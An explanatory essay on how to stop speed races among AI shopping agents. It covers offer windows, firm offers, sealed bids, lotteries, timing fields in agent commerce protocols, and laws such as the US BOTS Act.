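A buyer's agent can stop a race between sellers by waiting for several offers before accepting one. When several buyers want the same item, an agent that waits loses it, so the seller or the marketplace has to set a rule. Workable rules exist for both cases, but the main agent protocols contain hardly any of them. The nearest legal model is the American ban on ticket bots, which lets ticket sellers choose their own rules and punishes people who get around those rules.

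### The race a buyer can end alone

Suppose a buyer's agent asks three shops the price of a bicycle pump. One offers $12 after 1 second, another $11 after 3 seconds and the last $9 after 8 seconds. The agent pays $12 if it accepts the first offer at once, but $9 if it waits out a ten-second offer window.

The window also changes what the shops gain from speed. If the agent accepts at once, the $9 shop can win the sale by cutting its reply time to under a second, and can then charge $12. If the agent waits, the shop wins at $9 without getting faster, and its rivals have to cut their prices to compete.

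The agent risks letting an offer lapse while it waits. Suppose every open offer has the same chance of lapsing in each second, and the buyer can always get a pump elsewhere for $15.

| How long an offer lasts on average | Average price with the window | Compared with accepting at once |
|---|---|---|
| It never lapses | $9.00 | $3.00 less |
| 1 minute | $9.07 | $2.93 less |
| 10 seconds | $9.62 | $2.38 less |
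| 2 seconds | $12.70 | $0.70 more |

The window saves money if offers last more than about 2.6 seconds on average. But when the agent gets the $12 offer, it isn't certain that better ones will follow. If offers last a minute on average and no other shop replies, waiting costs the buyer an average of 42 cents. With offers lasting that long, the window is worth using if the chance of getting the other two offers is above about one in eight.

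Ten seconds would be too short for shops whose agents run on large models, some of which took 30 seconds per reply in the freight tournament. A longer window doesn't have to mean a longer wait, because the buyer's agent can close it as soon as every shop has answered. The buyer can set this up without anyone's permission by having the agent's software block payments until the window closes, so that first-proposal bias can't lead the model to buy early.

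### The race a buyer cannot end

Suppose Ann and Ben both want the only folding bike on sale, listed at $65. If Ann's agent takes ten seconds to consider the price and Ben's doesn't, Ben gets the bike. Ann and Ben would both be better off if both agents took the time to consider the price, but neither can count on the other's agent to do so.

The seller can end this race by taking bids until noon and accepting the best one. That will often bring a better price too. The seller might still hesitate if impatient buyers could go to another listing that accepts immediately. A marketplace can remove that worry by giving every listing of the same kind the same bidding period.

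Stopping the race is harder when the seller has no reason to care who wins. A concert hall that sells out at $50 a ticket gets the same money whether the tickets go to fans or to the reseller with the fastest program. The pressure for a fairer rule then has to come from customers, performers or the law.

### Rules for haggling

An offer window works only if the offers last until it closes. A shop could make its offer expire after two seconds to force a quick answer. A marketplace can prevent this by requiring every offer to stay valid for at least the length of the window, plus some time for the buyer to choose.

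The seller bears the risk, because they have to honour the price even if news makes it too low. For most goods this will rarely matter over a minute or two. Firm offers are a bigger problem for someone selling a single item, who can't sell it to anyone else while an offer is open. With a one-minute minimum, a seller could take ten minutes to make firm offers to ten buyers in turn. Agents could also collect firm offers they don't intend to accept, so the marketplace would need to limit how many each buyer can hold.

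Marketplaces can also limit messages instead of time. GPT-5.1 agents closed nearly all their deals under a message limit and very few against a clock they couldn't see. Marketplaces still need some time limit, or an agent could stall forever. With eight messages and up to ten minutes for each, a negotiation could take 80 minutes.

Like a deadline, a message limit favors whichever agent makes the final offer. The folding bike would sell for $79 if that is the seller's agent and $31 if it is the buyer's. The marketplace could toss a coin just before the final offer to decide who makes it. Each side would then expect an average price of $55, so neither should accept a much worse price beforehand.

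Calling on agents in random order, as Project Deal did, removes the reward for speed. It can be slow, though. If a marketplace calls on 69 agents one at a time and each takes ten seconds, an agent gets a turn about every eleven and a half minutes. The marketplace also has to control when each agent acts, which is easy when it runs all of them. On the open internet, it would have to collect messages for a while and shuffle them. Anyone who registered several agents would also get extra turns.

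### Sealed limits and sealed bids

Two agents could avoid haggling by giving their price limits to a neutral mediator, so that replying faster would not affect the price. If the seller's agent reports a minimum of $30 and the buyer's agent reports a maximum of $80, the mediator sets the price halfway, at $55.

But both sides gain by exaggerating. If the buyer's agent reports $60, the price drops to $45. If both exaggerate too much, they miss a deal that would have suited them. In 1983, the economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson worked out how much each side would exaggerate. Suppose each limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $30 to $80. In one equilibrium, a buyer with an $80 limit reports $67.50 and a seller with a $30 limit reports $42.50. They still trade at $55, but any pair whose true limits are less than $12.50 apart fails to trade.

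The mediator then achieves about 84% of the possible gains from trade. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the same year that no voluntary scheme can do better in this case without a subsidy. The mediator could instead name a fixed price of $55 and ask each side to accept or refuse. Neither side would gain by lying, but together they would get only 75% of the possible gains.

The mediator also learns both sides' limits. A marketplace that earns a percentage of each sale would profit from setting prices higher, and it could store a buyer's limit and use it in later sales. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that parties could commit their agents in advance to protocols that disclose only relevant answers. Their example is a job seeker who wants to ask about maternity leave without the employer drawing conclusions. A similar protocol could reveal only whether the buyer's and seller's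 limits overlap.

With several buyers, sealed bids are simpler. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) studies markets in which AI agents bid for the right to answer a user's prompt. The highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, so it doesn't have to trust the platform to report the second-highest bid honestly. An announced rule breaks ties using only the bids, so bidding early gives no advantage.

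Bidders in such an auction offer less than the item is worth to them, since they would otherwise gain nothing by winning. As a result, the bidder who values the item most can lose. If Ann would pay $80 for the bike but bids $50, while Ben would pay $60 and bids $55, Ben wins and $20 of value is lost.

Researchers had already shown that, in equilibrium, this kind of auction achieves at least 63% of the best possible value on average, and at least 86.5% if the bidders' values are independent. Trivedi and colleagues show that competition raises the 63% guarantee to 82% if at least two bidders always value the item at no less than half the average highest value.

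Competition raises the guarantee less when it sometimes fails. Suppose that 90% of the time, a certain number of bidders value the item at 90% or more of the average top value. With two such bidders, the guarantee stays at 63%. It rises to about 74% with four and about 84% with sixteen. These are worst cases, and losses in the simulations were often much smaller. The proofs apply to any single item sold under the same assumptions, including a bike, but the simulations covered only prompts. A sealed auction removes the reward for speed, but a better model still has an advantage because each agent has to judge how far below its limit to bid.

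### Lotteries for scarce goods

A seller who wants to keep the price low can hold a lottery. Suppose a concert hall has 500 tickets at $50, and 5,000 fans enter over one day. Each has a 10% chance of getting a ticket, whether their agent enters in the first second or the last. Fans wait up to a day for the result, and a ticket may go to someone who values it at $60 when another fan would have paid $200. Allowing resale would fix some of those mismatches but also give resellers a reason to enter.

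The lottery also needs a way to stop people from entering many times. Tomašev and colleagues propose proof of personhood, a credential showing that an account belongs to a unique human being. They describe BrightID, which checks people through their connections to others it has already verified, and Worldcoin, which scans the iris. Both require people to give up some privacy, and Shahidi and colleagues note that such systems need mass adoption to make a large difference. A concert hall can more simply print the winner's name on the ticket and check it at the door.

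### What agent protocols specify about time

Agents from different companies need shared protocols to exchange messages and payments, and these protocols would be a natural place for timing rules. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers how one agent gives work to another. Google released it in April 2025, and the Agentic AI Foundation now hosts it. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, describes four standard objects: an agent's description of itself, a task, a message and a task's output. None of them is an offer, so two agents that negotiate through A2A have to put the price and any expiry time in their messages.

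By default, a request sent through A2A doesn't return until the other agent has finished or needs more input. In the bicycle pump example, an agent that called the three shops one after another would need 12 seconds to hear from all of them. If it set an option to return immediately, it could contact all three at once and have every offer after 8 seconds. The timeout of 10 to 30 seconds that Ghumare mentions applies to delivering a notification, so a slow agent can acknowledge the notification and then take longer to process it.

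The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) covers shopping, from browsing a catalogue to placing an order. In UCP, "negotiation" means working out which features the shop and the agent both support, not bargaining over price. UCP's *Checkout Capability* lets a shop set an expiry time for a checkout session, with a default of six hours. The expiry time limits the session but doesn't promise to hold the price or the stock. An item can still run out, and the protocol has a standard error message for this. The checkout rules don't cover which agent gets the last item when two want it.

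UCP has one feature that slows agents down, which is that by default they have to hand the checkout over to a screen where the user reviews and places the order. That takes a person at least a few seconds, so a lead of a few milliseconds rarely matters. Agents can skip this step when a shop supports an extension that lets them pay with authority their users gave them earlier.

That extension uses the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which gives shops and payment firms proof of what a user authorised. One standard case in the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* is an agent that buys two concert tickets "as soon as they become available". If many users give that instruction, their agents will race each other for the tickets.

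AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends that an advance authorisation expire as soon as the task allows. It also forbids an agent from presenting a second such authorisation until the shop has rejected the first. This rule stops an agent from committing to several offers and choosing between them later, but it could hurt a buyer in a race. If a shop takes 30 seconds to report that its tickets are gone, the agent can't try another shop in the meantime.

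AP2 also comes closest to a firm offer. The shop must sign the cart it puts together for a user, which signals that it will fulfil the order. A third-party AP2 library on Docs.rs includes an expiry time for these carts. A signed price with an expiry time provides what an offer window requires, but the shop could still set the expiry at two seconds.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol is a rival standard developed by Stripe, OpenAI and Meta, according to Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol*. OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec* (September 2025 version) lists the fields that a shop returns when it opens a checkout session. They include the items, totals and delivery options, but no expiry time. The payment token has an expiry time and a maximum amount, according to a guide by the company Eco. So the protocol limits how long the agent may spend the money, but the session fields don't show how long the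 shop will honor its price.

Two extra fields, one for when an offer expires and one for when the buyer will decide, would cover most of what an offer window needs. UCP lets anyone publish an extension, so a group of shops and agent developers could add these fields without waiting for a new version of UCP. However, an extension takes effect only when both sides support it, and a shop that profits from answering first could choose not to.

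### High-frequency negotiation and equal budgets

Tomašev and colleagues predict a rise in high-frequency negotiation. They see a possible benefit in it, because the extra computing could help agents work out what different people want and find compromises. But small disadvantages add up when agents make far more deals than people could. Haiku's buyers overpaid by an average of $2.45 in Project Deal, which would come to almost $900 a year at one purchase a day.

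They also worry about sudden crashes like the 2010 American stock market crash, which many researchers blame partly on automated trading. One of their suggestions is to give agents a separate currency and control its exchange for ordinary money. Trouble in the agents' market would then spread less easily to everyone else.

Shahidi and colleagues instead expect agents to be able to start negotiating earlier and keep going for longer. Economic models usually assume that bargainers hurry because human time is scarce, but an agent is limited by computing power instead. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of an agent that begins negotiating in January 2026 for a rental in the summer of 2027. If they are right, the best agent for many purchases will be the most persistent, not the fastest. Both views are predictions, and nobody has yet observed high-frequency negotiation in a real consumer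 market.

To make outcomes fairer, Tomašev and colleagues borrow an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user's agent would get the same amount of the agents' currency and use it to bid for shared resources, such as computing power, data or priority in a queue. Speed would then be something users could buy from equal budgets, so someone who cared about getting concert tickets could spend currency on priority while others saved theirs for something else.

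The result is a success if nobody would rather have another person's purchases and remaining credits than their own. Suppose Ann and Ben start with 100 credits each and want to book a holiday. Ann's agent pays 70 for a house by the beach, and Ben's pays 30 for a flat near a railway station. This succeeds if Ann prefers the house with 30 credits left and Ben prefers the flat with 70 left.

Tomašev and colleagues themselves note that equal budgets don't guarantee equal results, because a more capable agent may bid more cleverly or get more out of what it buys. They also note that people without agents would be left out unless someone made separate arrangements for them, that views of fairness differ between cultures, and that a fair allocation can reduce the total benefit.

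Equal budgets would also fail if people could freely buy more credits with money. The auction has to ignore arrival time, because if it sold priority at a fixed price on a first-come basis, fast agents would race to buy it. The idea suits a shared resource that one organisation controls, such as computing time at a university. It seems much harder to apply to the sale of a second-hand bike, because the owner wants real money.

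### The law on bots

American law already deals with one race between automated buyers. The Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016 covers public events at venues that hold more than 200 people. It bans bypassing a ticket seller's technical measures for enforcing purchase limits or protecting its posted rules for the order of purchases. It also bans reselling tickets obtained that way if the reseller took part or should have known. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can enforce it.

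The Act doesn't ban speed. Congress let the seller choose a fair rule and made that rule enforceable. If a ticket site serves customers in order of arrival and permits agents, an agent that answers in a millisecond breaks no rule as long as it respects the limits. If the site announces a lottery instead, the Act can apply to someone who defeats its safeguards to enter a thousand times.

Enforcement began slowly, and the FTC didn't bring its first cases until January 2021, against three ticket brokers in New York. The settlements set penalties of about $31 million, but the brokers had to pay only $3.7 million because they couldn't afford more. In March 2025 President Trump ordered the FTC to enforce the Act rigorously. That August it sued Key Investment Group, a broker in Maryland, alleging that the company had used thousands of Ticketmaster accounts to buy more than 379,000 tickets in just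 over a year. In September 2025 the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its owner, Live Nation, partly for allegedly letting brokers exceed the limits. Ticketmaster earns fees on resale, and sellers that do so may have little interest in enforcing their own rules.

The Act covers only event tickets. Members of Congress have proposed similar rules for online shops in bills known as the Stopping Grinch Bots Act. The European Union bans traders from reselling tickets to consumers if the traders used automated means to get around purchase limits or other rules.

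Other laws apply to parts of the problem. EU consumer law bans traders from falsely claiming that an offer will be available for only a very short time to force an immediate decision. A shop that told every buyer's agent its price would expire in two seconds, then kept offering it, might break that rule. It is less clear how courts would treat a false claim that only software had read. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority told businesses in March 2026 that they are as responsible under consumer law for their AI agents as for their staff. That helps a customer whom a shop's agent has misled, but it doesn't determine which customer the shop must serve first.

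Contract law could support minimum validity periods. In most American states, a merchant who signs a written offer to sell goods and promises to keep it open for a set time can't withdraw it during that time, up to three months. A signed AP2 cart with an expiry time might count as such an offer, depending on its wording.

Anthropic wrote after Project Deal that the policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet". Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* lists open questions, including whether a general instruction authorises a particular deal and who pays when an agent makes a bad one. The gap is smaller than Anthropic's remark suggests, because nearly every American state has adopted a law under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviews it. Timing gets little attention in this debate.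 Shahidi and colleagues' discussion of regulation covers market power, liability, privacy and access to data, but no rules about who goes first.

### Who could enforce a timing rule?

A single marketplace can enforce its own rules by refusing messages that arrive outside the window or removing sellers who withdraw firm offers, but it has no power elsewhere. If its ten-minute windows annoy buyers, they may move to a site that accepts offers immediately.

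The groups that write the protocols could adopt the same fields for offer expiry and decision time. UCP lists Google, Amazon, Walmart, Shopify and Microsoft among its developers, and AP2's standards work is moving to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body. Most large shops could then support the fields. The groups could also test whether a company's software handles the fields correctly, but they can't make a company use them. Competition authorities might object if rival shops went further and agreed to slow down their replies, because shops compete partly on fast service.

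Payment firms have more power, since an agent can't complete a purchase without them. AP2 lets developers define new conditions that a payment must meet, and the firm that supplies the payment details has to check those conditions before releasing the details. A user could add a condition that blocks payment until the offer window closes. The payment firm would then stop an agent that tried to accept the first offer too soon. This wouldn't help Ann against Ben, since Ben could leave the condition out.

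A rule for competing buyers across several marketplaces would therefore probably need a law, with a regulator such as the FTC to enforce it. Lawmakers could extend the BOTS Act's approach to other scarce goods, so that each seller would post its rule and the regulator would act against anyone who evaded it. Sellers could still choose first come, first served instead of a lottery. A law requiring lotteries would have to define which goods are scarce enough, and it would slow down many sales in which nobody was racing.

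Any rule that applies only to agents also depends on recognising them. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent that, according to Amazon, posed as an ordinary web browser. UCP requests carry a link to the agent's profile, but an agent could avoid a delay by using the shop's normal website. A lottery or an offer window that treats everyone alike avoids this problem, because the seller doesn't need to know whether a person or a program sent the order.
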